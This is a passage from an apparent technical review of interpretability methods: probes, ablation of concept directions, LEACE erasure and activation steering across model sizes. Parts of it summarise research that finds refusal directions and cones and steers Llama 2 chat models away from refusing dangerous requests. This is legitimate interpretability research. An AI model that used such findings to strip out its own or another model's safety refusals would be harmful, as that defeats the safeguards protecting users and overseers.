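Testing on new texts removes this advantage, because a probe trained on random labels will do no better than chance on them at any width. Wider models can even be at a disadvantage, because the probe has to estimate a direction in more dimensions from the same number of texts. Suppose two classes differ by two standard deviations, again with evenly spread noise. A probe using the true direction would have an AUROC of 0.92, but one that estimated the direction from 250 texts per class would have about 0.80 at width 896 and 0.68 at width 4,096. This could partly explain a falling score like Gemma 2's.

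Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis shows how much of a score comes from the experimenter's choices. Vicidomini did this for 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, including the search for the best layer. The shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.59, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.66. The real labels gave 0.94, which was clearly not due to chance, but a score of 0.6 could easily have been.

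Neither check detects when a probe relies on a real difference between the classes other than the intended one. Devbunova's first probe would pass both, because benchmark questions look different from user requests. Detecting this problem requires new datasets in which the concept varies independently of the properties that usually accompany it.

Testing a model before training can also expose the problem. In Olmo 3 7B, difference-in-means directions distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly close to initialization, even on held-out prompts. An untrained model has not learned to represent harm, so the directions must have reflected differences in wording or structure. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUROCs for some kinds of harm from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near 1. When each harmless prompt kept the structure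 of a harmful one, the AUROC started close to chance and rose with training, as expected for a learned concept.

The activations before the first layer offer a similar check. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop so that both sentences in a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer, and the AUROC before the first layer was already 0.53 on average. The gap between the full probe and the single direction also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth looked almost one-dimensional even though the direction was partly detecting the answer word.

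### How directions change through 29 models

Even a well-controlled probe's result depends on the layer it comes from. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, through the layers of 29 base models (models without instruction tuning), the smallest with 70 million parameters. Henry computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from about 250 pairs of texts, and measured separation as the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. Each peak in separation marks a region of layers where the concept forms, and concepts had an average of 2.2 such regions.

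The directions changed a lot within these regions. The direction at the start of a region overlapped with the direction at the end by only 0.285 on average, with model averages ranging from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B. Noise explains little of this change, since directions estimated from separate halves of the data at the same layer overlapped by about 0.97 in seven of the eight models checked.

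Henry then compared ablating the direction just after each region with ablating it at the peak. The later ablation reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%). But it reduced separation more than ablation at other layers of similar depth in only 263 (53%), about what chance would give. The advantage therefore comes from intervening later, when fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept. The advantage showed no clear trend with model size. A difference between types of attention in the first version of the study also disappeared in the second, which had six more models and some new measurements.

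In another control, ablating a concept direction reduced separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. Separation therefore depends on the concept direction, but the ratio of these numbers is a poor way to compare models of different sizes. In a model of width $d$, a random direction carries about $1/d$ of the activation's variance, so the ratio would grow with width even if ablating the concept direction had the same effect.

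### Why a readable concept may not be removable

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether directions that distinguish true statements from false ones well control the models' answers. They added or subtracted the directions while the models judged Spanish translations. An effect of 0 in the table means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse.

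| Statements used to find the direction | Method | Llama 2 13B: false to true, true to false | Llama 2 70B: false to true, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Number comparisons | Difference-in-means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |

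The methods classified the translations about equally well, but the logistic regression directions had much weaker effects in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, like the sentiment probe in the first section, tilts its direction to avoid overlapping features, which moves it away from the direction the model uses.

In the 70B model, the two methods had more similar effects. Less overlap in the wider model would explain this, so the result gives the hypothesis some support. But the comparison covers only two models, and effects close to the maximum of about 1 could hide a remaining difference.

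Removing the right direction may still leave much of the concept behind. In Llama 3.2 3B, the full probe scored 0.903 at detecting truth and the single direction scored 0.785, so much of the readable information lay outside that direction. Henry's ablations also left about a third of the separation on average. A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much removing the direction would harm anything else in the model.

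## What removing one direction does to the rest

The algebra of directional ablation shows that removing one direction does very little harm to unrelated features, even in a small model, so a larger model has very little room to improve.

### The share another feature loses

As before, ablation turns each activation $x$ into $x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$, where $r$ is the direction to remove, scaled to length 1. Let another feature have the direction $g$, also of length 1. Taking the dot product with $g$ gives its new reading:

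$$g \cdot x' = g \cdot x - (r \cdot x)(r \cdot g)$$

If the activation contains only the other feature, so that $x = g$, then $r \cdot x$ equals the overlap $r \cdot g$. Removing $r$ lowers the reading along $g$ from 1 to $1 - (r \cdot g)^2$, so the feature loses a share equal to the squared overlap.

| Other feature | Overlap with removed direction | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, width 3,072 (3B Llama) | 0.018 | 0.03% |
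| Random direction, width 8,192 (70B Llama) | 0.011 | 0.01% |
| Median other concept, removing warmth (Qwen3-8B) | 0.163 | 2.7% |
| Moderately related concept, any width | 0.3 | 9% |
| Lying, removing sycophancy (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.59 | 35% |
| Empathy, removing warmth (Qwen3-8B) | 0.943 | 89% |

After one direction is removed, an unrelated feature would keep about 0.02 percentage points more of its strength in the 70B Llama than in the 3B. Even the most affected of 100,000 random features would typically lose only about 0.6% of its strength in the narrower 3B model and 0.2% in the wider 70B model.

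Few features are active at once, which limits how much the small losses can add up. If 100 features of strength 1 are active and their directions are random, ablation removes an average squared length of $100/d$. At width $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 3% of the squared length of one of the 100 features.

In practice the removed feature is often active too. Suppose $x = 5r + g$, where $r$ is the removed direction and $g$ is another feature's direction. If their overlap is 0.018, the reading along $g$ falls from 1.09 to just under 1. If it is 0.3, the reading falls from 2.5 to 0.91. Nearly all of the change comes from losing the removed feature's interference, which may be an improvement but can also do harm. In the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, the overlaps between words that occurred together made each word evidence for the others, so removing one would take away some of that evidence.

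Extra width alone therefore only reduces a loss that is already negligible. If removing a direction noticeably harms something else, the likely causes are related features, a badly estimated direction, an offset in the activations, or later layers that depend on the removed direction. Width helps with related features only if it reduces their overlap, which training can also do at a fixed width. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) added a penalty on overlap between learned features while fine-tuning a 2B-parameter model. Stronger penalties steadily reduced the overlap, with no significant change in accuracy on school-level maths problems.

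Garg and colleagues showed that a feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature, whereas the squared-overlap rule assumes that later layers read $g$ along $g$. If the probe is $p$, with $p \cdot g = 1$, the loss is $(r \cdot g)(r \cdot p)$, which can be zero even when the two features overlap a lot. In the first section's example, sentiment had the direction $(1, 0)$ and formality $(1/2, \sqrt 3/2)$. Ablating sentiment doesn't change the reading of a formality probe along $(0, 2/\sqrt 3)$, but a probe along the formality direction loses a quarter of its reading.

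So the rule can overstate the damage, though some damage does seem to occur in real models. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering along one direction also shifted others, roughly in proportion to their overlap, which would be surprising if later layers read each concept with a probe that ignored the others.

### Estimation error

A direction estimated from too few texts is partly noise. Suppose the estimate is $t + e$, where $t$ is the true difference between the two sides and $e$ is noise nearly perpendicular to it. Two independent estimates then overlap by

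$$A = \frac{\|t\|^2}{\|t\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

The squared overlap between one estimate and the true direction is also $A$, so the agreement between two independent estimates equals the share of the concept that ablating one of them would remove.

For the concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, that share is 39–47% with 8 stories per side, 91–93% with 128 and over 99% with 500. The simple noise model fits the first two figures very well, because sixteen times the data should make $\|e\|^2$ sixteen times smaller, which would raise the share from 39–47% to 91–93%.

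If the noise is spread evenly over all dimensions, removing the estimated direction barely affects other features, and the main problem is that much of the target feature remains. But noise is largest where activations vary most. Suppose half of the noise lies along one direction, such as the topic of the stories. At any model width, ablating an estimate with an agreement of 0.43 would then remove about 28% of the topic feature, and ablating one with an agreement of 0.92 would remove 4%.

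Greater width can also make the estimate worse. In the previous section's example with 250 texts per class, ablating the estimated direction would remove 36% of the concept at width 896 but only 11% at width 4,096. An experimenter who used the same texts for both models might conclude that the larger one is harder to edit, when the difference came from a noisier estimate.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured convergence for 36 behaviours in a 7B Llama 2 model. For most of them, the vector from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were among the 500, so convergence looks faster than it is. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.95 measured this way means that ablating the 150-pair vector would remove about 86% of the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed directions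 from two separate halves of 50 items each, and their cosine was 0.82.

The concepts that matter most for correcting models may need the most data. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors converged more slowly when stories on the two sides of a concept used similar words. A story about lying can share nearly all its vocabulary with a story about telling the truth. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% of concepts in every model tested.

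More texts of the same kind won't fix a systematic error in a concept vector. Vectors from stories written by different language models agreed at only about 0.87, even though they still classified stories almost perfectly. Ablating the vector from one writer's stories would leave about a quarter ($1 - 0.87^2$) of the concept as it appears in the other's. Changing the language or genre of the stories had a smaller effect, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.96.

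*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tries to correct this by splitting a concept's direction into a part shared across several environments and perpendicular parts specific to each. On one hard test of generalisation, the best single direction classified 95.8% of examples correctly, and every version of the new method classified over 99% correctly. The test measured classification rather than the effects of removal, but removing only the shared part might also remove less information specific to one set of texts.

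### Offsets and mean-centring

Difference-in-means cancels any constant that all activations share. Ablation doesn't, because it acts on the whole activation.

Suppose readings along a flattery direction average 18 in texts without flattery and 22 in texts with it. Ablation sets both to 0. This removes the difference of 4, but it also lowers the reading of every text by about 20, including texts with no flattery. The reading of a feature that overlaps with flattery by 0.3 then shifts by about 6. Even an unrelated feature shifts by about 0.36 at width 3,072 and 0.22 at width 8,192, which isn't negligible if features have a strength of around 1.

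Here width does help somewhat, but there is an easier solution. Let $\mu$ be the average activation, and remove only the deviation from it:

$$x' = x - \big(r \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,r$$

Every text now has the value 20 along $r$, so a typical text moves by 2 instead of 20, and all the side effects shrink tenfold. If $\mu$ is instead the average over texts without flattery, the average position of those texts doesn't change.

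An offset does more damage if it gets into the direction itself. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the feature, $b$ is an offset common to all texts and $v_i$ is everything particular to text $i$. Averaging over texts with the feature gives roughly $\alpha f + b$. Mean-centring subtracts the average over ordinary training text, which is roughly $b$. If $b$ is ten times as long as $\alpha f$ and perpendicular to it, ablating the uncentred average would remove 99% of the offset and only 1% of the feature.

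"Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring" computes vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and lists the tokens closest to each. Without centring, which subtracts the mean activation, all three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious". In GPT-J-6B, centring also raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at the highlighted layer, though it didn't help at every layer. These experiments added vectors instead of ablating them, but an uncentred direction would contain the same error in either case.

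### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), asked which edit removes a concept with the least change to everything else. They count a concept as removed when no linear predictor of it can beat a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. They prove that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for inputs with and without the concept.

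One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex error measure, a linear predictor's average error on a class is at least its error at the class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the predictor gives the same output at that point for both, so a constant guess would do at least as well.

Ablating the exact difference-in-means direction also makes the averages equal. It therefore already removes all the linear information in this sense, and the methods differ in what else they change. For a yes-or-no concept with a difference in means of $\delta$, and activations with mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the LEACE formula reduces to

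$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like ablation, this method moves the activation along $\delta$. But the distance depends on the activation's component along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation is the special case in which activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Real activations have neither property.

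If sentiment and formality in the earlier example vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, LEACE measures sentiment along $(1, -1/\sqrt 3)$, the probe from the first section that ignores formality, and subtracts that much of $(1, 0)$. This removes sentiment and leaves formality unchanged. Ordinary ablation also removes a quarter of the formality reading, and it changes the activations more, with a mean squared change of 1.25 instead of 1. So a better edit can sometimes avoid the side effects of an overlap as large as 0.5 without any extra width.

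It can't do this perfectly for every feature when there are more features than dimensions. Correlated concepts are also a problem. If positive reviews tend to be more formal, $\delta$ includes some formality, and LEACE removes that too. Wider models need more data to estimate $\Sigma$, which has about 8 million distinct entries at width 4,096 and 34 million at width 8,192. Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens to fit their edits.

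The guarantee covers only linear predictors and average error. Two groups can have equal means but differently shaped distributions, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may then still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use the differences that remain.

Still, the choice of edit matters a lot. Belrose and colleagues erased grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. They also tested SAL, which neither corrects for the mean nor adjusts for correlations between features. When they erased the same kind of information at every layer of a 7B LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to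 3.24 with SAL. This gap comes entirely from the method, since the model's width was the same in both cases.

### Concepts with several dimensions

If a concept fills several dimensions, removing one leaves the others. If it has three equally strong dimensions, two-thirds of its variance would remain. Removing five perpendicular directions would take away only about $5/d$ of an unrelated feature's squared length, or 0.16% at width 3,072. But a related feature with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to each of the five would lose 45%.

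The number of dimensions needed to represent a concept can depend on the layer. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compared single vectors with conceptors, which are soft projections onto several dimensions at once. Conceptors had the biggest advantage in layers 3 to 10 for sentiment and layers 15 to 24 for political leaning, which were also the layers where each concept filled the most dimensions. Where a concept was nearly one-dimensional, a single vector worked about as well. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, also selects the number of dimensions separately for each concept.

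An edit that leaves most of a concept in place can appear to have few side effects. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found two directions that could steer a model's moral judgements. Ablating them at one layer had almost no selective effect, which the paper attributes to the model encoding the same information in more than one place.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of directions that control whether a model refuses a request. They call such a set a concept cone, which contains every mixture, with no negative weights, of a few perpendicular vectors. A two-dimensional cone is like all the compass directions between north and east. They found the vectors by numerical optimisation, aiming for directions that weaken refusal when ablated, strengthen it when added, and leave answers to unrelated prompts unchanged when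 ablated.

The third aim seems to help. Removing single directions found this way lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, about 40% less than removing difference-in-means directions did in the same models.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, adding dimensions made the cones less reliable in models of every size, but reliability declined faster in smaller models. They suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model) leaves room for more distinct directions that control the behaviour.

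That is plausible, but a wider model also gives the optimiser more numbers to adjust, and depth and training also differ between models. The search isn't fully reliable. When Yu and colleagues looked for truth cones in Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate was 45% with two dimensions and 79% with four. A working four-dimensional cone contains several two-dimensional ones, so the two-dimensional search probably missed a better answer. They found no meaningful cone for sentiment.

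Higher-dimensional cones wouldn't reduce the side effects of removing a direction, because the more directions control a behaviour, the more ways an edit aimed at something else can disturb it.

### Dependence in later layers

If $r \cdot g = 0$, ablating $r$ leaves the reading along $g$ unchanged at the layer where the edit happens, but can change it at later layers. Take the first section's example of a star rating worked out from sentiment. Let $r$ be sentiment, $g$ the rating, and $x = 2r + g$ the activation, and suppose the next layer adds 0.8 times the sentiment reading along $g$. Normally the rating reading becomes $1 + 1.6 = 2.6$. With sentiment ablated it stays at 1, a 62% loss despite zero overlap, and this calculation does not depend on the model's width.

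Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They optimised a direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction for the same behaviour. They then ablated each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 prompts. In later layers, ablating either direction weakened the other.

They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Write $x_l$ for the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x_l^{-r}$ for the activation there when $r$ has been ablated at every layer so far. The directions $r$ and $g$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

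$$\cos(x_l, g) = \cos(x_l^{-r}, g) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x_l, r) = \cos(x_l^{-g}, r)$$

This condition compares two runs of the model, so it detects effects that pass through the layers in between, which checking two fixed vectors for orthogonality would miss. The star-rating example satisfies orthogonality but fails this condition.

The test has limits. The cosine can change slightly even when the activation's component along $g$ doesn't, because ablation shortens the activation and the cosine depends on its length. Wollschläger and colleagues also tracked only the last token, on one kind of prompt. And two directions can pass the test even if both affect something nobody measured.

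Adding a penalty for changes in these cosines produced several directions that were nearly independent in this sense and still affected the behaviour, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. So a single behaviour can have several fairly separate mechanisms even in a 2B model, and removing the most obvious direction may leave some of them working.

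*Rule vs. Consequence* tested independence another way, by checking whether the order of two interventions matters. Its two directions gave a difference of 0.719 between the two orders, compared with an average of 0.915 for random pairs. The paper takes this as a sign of separate pathways, but about 8% of the random pairs had a difference at least as small.

Later layers can also restore what an edit removed, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* took a direction from layer 40 and ablated it at all 80 layers. Doing this with a random direction doesn't multiply the loss by 80, because after the first ablation there is nothing more to remove until another layer writes to that direction. Ablating a concept direction at every layer is riskier. Henry found that concept directions rotate considerably between layers, so the direction for flattery at layer 40 might represent something else at layer 10.

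Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 and similar models also collect sentiment information at commas and other neutral tokens, which an edit confined to words like "horrible" would miss. Ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone removed 36% of above-chance accuracy, nearly half the effect of ablating it everywhere.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing even a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in the other, while the behaviour under study stayed the same. Once a nearly tied choice like "cup" or "glass" flips, the model generates every later word from different preceding text. An experimenter who counted altered answers as side effects would therefore find a large effect where the algebra predicts almost none.

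## How strongly larger models respond to an added direction

Ablation removes everything along a direction, but when adding a direction, the experimenter must choose a strength, which changes the side effects. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a correlation of 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B between the length of the added vector and how much it changed predictions on unrelated prompts. A model that barely responds to steering will also show few side effects, as with the weaker spillover in the 70B Llama. Comparing side effects across model sizes therefore requires first measuring how much steering changes the intended behavior in each model.

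### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali and colleagues measured this response in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector from pairs of answers to dangerous requests, one refusing and one complying. They added it at every token, one layer at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the refusing answer on test questions. They then fitted the largest change in each model with

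$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak effect.

This curve has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only three data points. It can pass through almost any three steadily falling values, so a good fit is no evidence that the formula is right, and testing it would require a fourth model size.

The formula gives a peak effect of 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. At 1 billion parameters it gives 1.66, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

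At every model size, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to move in the other direction. If the larger models give more confident answers, a ceiling like this could also make them seem more resistant to steering than they are, as it could in Kozlowski and Boutyline's comparison.

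Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to the average length of the activation differences between paired answers, not to the length of the residual stream. At the same multiplier, the added vector could also have been smaller relative to the residual stream in the larger models.

### Evidence for steerability in larger models

Billa's results for five Pythia models seem to show the opposite trend. Each of the 23 concepts had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa called a concept steerable if, at the best layer, the logit lens produced the right answer for more than 10% of prompts. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an earlier layer.

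| Pythia model | Steerable concepts (of 23) | Mean rise in target probability when steered |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 0.037 |

The count of steerable concepts is a prediction, and the last column gives the measured effect of steering. The mean effect more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but it was already as high in the 410M model as in the largest. The prediction can also be wrong for individual concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was right for 27% of prompts about even and odd numbers, yet steering raised the target probability by less than one percentage point.

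Logit-lens accuracy is also higher on prompts the model answers correctly. For five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, such as arithmetic and geography, it was 47% to 95% on those prompts and at most 17% on the others. The count in Pythia may rise with model size largely because larger models answer more prompts correctly.

Other work suggests that larger models look resistant to steering when experimenters use settings that suit smaller ones. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) steered honesty by training small changes to the weights instead of adding a fixed vector. The steering score rises with intended changes in answers to moral dilemmas and falls with reversed or unrelated ones. With default settings, it dropped from 38.7 for the 270M Gemma 3 model to 31.2 for the 1B model and 5.5 for the 4B model. After a search over settings, the 12B model scored 43.9. Qwen3 14B scored 25.7 after a similar search,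 compared with 9.3 for Qwen3 4B with default settings.

Clark concludes that the decline probably reflects how much effort went into finding good settings. This is plausible because Clark focused on the 1B Gemma, which was small enough to run more than 2,400 times. But the high scores at 12B and 14B come from exploratory runs, and scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so picking the best run somewhat exaggerates those high scores. Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 9.4, even after a search for good settings, so something other than size must also matter.

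In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) vary the steering strength within a single answer, increasing it when a probe scores an activation as less truthful. They developed the method mostly on a 7B model and report that it also works at 13B, 33B and 65B. Such results show that larger models can be steered, but not that they respond as strongly to a direction added at the same strength.

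### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much such trends depend on the measurement. They steered 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. For each concept, they computed a difference-in-means vector, $d$, from a few sentences about it and ten neutral ones, then added $d$ while the model processed neutral prompts.

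They began with a simple procedure: add the same multiple of $d$ in every model, at the same relative depth, and record the probability of the target word's first token. By this measure, the effect rose steadily from the 0.6B Qwen3 to the 14B, as if larger models were easier to steer. They then corrected the procedure in several ways:

1. They scaled the push to the residual stream. The vector $d$ was between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, depending on the model, with no clear relationship to size. The same multiple could therefore be more than twice as strong a push in one model as in another. Their corrected edit is $h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat d$, where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, $\|h\|$ is the length of the residual stream at that layer, and $c$ is the chosen fraction.
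2. They compared the target with a control. A push that makes every city more likely also raises the probability of "Paris". They therefore measured the change in $\log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{control})$, using words for Tokyo as the control for Paris. Logarithms also reduce the problem of probabilities that are already close to 0 or 1.
3. They checked that the particular direction mattered. A concept passed if its own vector raised this difference, the control's vector lowered it and random vectors did neither.
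4. They chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. They tried three depths (40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the model) and five values of $c$ from 0.25 to 4. They kept the combination that worked best on three-quarters of the 24 concepts and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every concept had been in the test set. Without the split, the best of fifteen noisy results would look better than it was.

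Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also reports strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, because that length changes with depth and architecture. All four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the length varies even between models of similar size.

The table shows the effect of the last correction. In the first two columns, Wu and colleagues had already scaled the added direction to the residual stream. The fixed setting was $c = 1$ at two-thirds of the model's depth.

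| Model | Concepts passing, fixed setting | Concepts passing, chosen setting | Mean effect, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With the fixed setting, someone who tested only the 1.7B and 14B models would conclude that steerability falls sharply with size. With the chosen settings, steering worked at every size, and the mean effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval of −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues therefore detected no trend, but could not exclude a moderate one. At the top of the interval, the effect would rise by 3.3 over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, compared with an average effect of about 12.

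This interval understates the uncertainty because Wu and colleagues resampled the 24 concepts but kept the same five models, whose effects vary a lot from one size to the next. An ordinary regression on the five means in the table gives almost the same slope, with a 95% interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. That interval is wide enough to include steerability falling to zero or more than doubling across these model sizes.

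The trend also remained after the corrections. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with every combination of raw or scaled strength and fixed or chosen settings, always comparing the target with a control. The slope was +0.22 with raw strength and a fixed setting (interval −0.02 to +0.62), and +0.31 with scaled strength and a chosen setting. So the apparent growth was weak evidence, but some growth may still be real.

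The kind of concept made more difference than any trend with model size. In Qwen3-8B, the mean effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts. The behaviours developers most want to correct, such as flattery, are more like abstract concepts than objects.

### The largest models in the audit

Wu and colleagues tested the five models above 20 billion parameters less thoroughly, with only two depths and three strengths, and with compressed weights. Steering worked in all five. They draw no conclusion about size from these models, but the comparisons within families are suggestive:

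| Model | Layers | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 22.9 |

The effect drops sharply in the 70B Llama and the 32B Qwen, which are much deeper than the smaller models in their families, but not in the 27B Gemma, which has only four more layers than the 9B. Depth might matter more than parameter count, but the pattern comes from only three families, and the smaller set of strengths could have missed the best one in some models. Compression is a less likely explanation for Qwen, because the effect in the 32B model was similar with and without it (4.9 and 4.3).

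The response drops roughly threefold from the 3B to the 70B Llama, less than the tenfold drop Kozlowski and Boutyline found. Their larger drop could come from using probabilities and a single layer in each model. It can't come from measuring the push in raw units, because they also scaled it to the residual stream.

### What counts as the same strength

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that scaling a push to the length of the residual stream does not guarantee that it has the same effect on the computation. Outlier dimensions are one reason. Suppose a residual stream has 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is about 32. A push with $c = 0.25$ then has length 8. If another model has the same coordinates plus one equal to 400, the length is about 401 and the same $c$ gives a push of length 100, about three times the combined length of the ordinary coordinates.

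Raw units also have an advantage, because adding one $d$ moves an average neutral text to where the average text about the concept lies, whatever the norm of the residual stream. This makes $d$ a natural unit for the amount of a concept, although noise can inflate it when it comes from only a few sentences. Raw units equalise the change in the concept across models, while scaling by the residual stream norm equalises the relative size of the push. A trend that appears with only one of these methods is hard to interpret.

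Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks and then falls. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, reports the same pattern in how strongly models expressed traits. If two models peak at different strengths, comparing them at a single strength can favour either one.

The best strength in the audit may also be too strong for practical use. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short story, adding the Paris direction at $c = 0.2$ gave a fluent story with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At $c = 0.35$, the model mostly repeated "Parisian". Four of the five strengths in the main experiment were above 0.35. The mean effects are also extreme. An increase of 12 in the log-probability difference makes the target words about 160,000 times as likely relative to the control words. The audit therefore measures how far steering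 can move a model's predictions, which may differ from how far it can move them while keeping the text coherent. Raj deals with this by choosing the strongest useful push that keeps the loss in accuracy within a set limit.

The best layer also depends on the task. Refusal in Llama 2 responded most at about 40% of the model's depth, but every Qwen3 model in the audit's main comparison did best at about 80%, the deepest option in the search. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris, there was no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". Adding a direction at a late layer can favour particular words almost directly, while a change in behaviour such as refusal may need more layers to take effect. Testing a model at a layer that suits one task could therefore make it look resistant on another.

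### Stable regions

If larger models do resist steering, one possible cause is that their output changes less smoothly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations $A$ and $B$ from two prompts after the first layer. They replaced $A$ with

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, measuring how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value.

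In an untrained model, the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. In trained models, when the prompts called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in two OLMo models (1B and 7B) and three Qwen2 models (0.5B to 7B), and found steeper jumps in larger models. The jumps also became steeper with more training.

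When the jump is steeper, less of the change happens along the rest of the path. Moving a fifth of the way to $B$ might produce 15% of the total change in a small model and 3% in a large one, while moving four-fifths of the way might produce 85% and 97%. The large model would then respond very little to weak pushes but almost fully to strong ones. Tuning the strength for each model would remove most of the large model's apparent resistance, while using the same weak push in both would exaggerate it.

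Depth probably doesn't fully explain the steeper jumps. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so any sharpening between them must come from something other than depth, such as width or training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar stable regions in several other families but not in Gemma. The two Gemma 2 models also responded unusually strongly in the audit, as we would expect if stable regions cause resistance. However, the experiment moved activations towards those of another real prompt, whereas steering can produce activations that no prompt would.

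### Error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel proposed in *Interim research report* (2024) that GPT-2 may have stable regions because superposition causes interference, which could build up if every layer computed with it. A network that filtered out small readings and passed on large ones would avoid this buildup. They found that pushing a real activation in a random direction changed the output less than pushing a random vector did.

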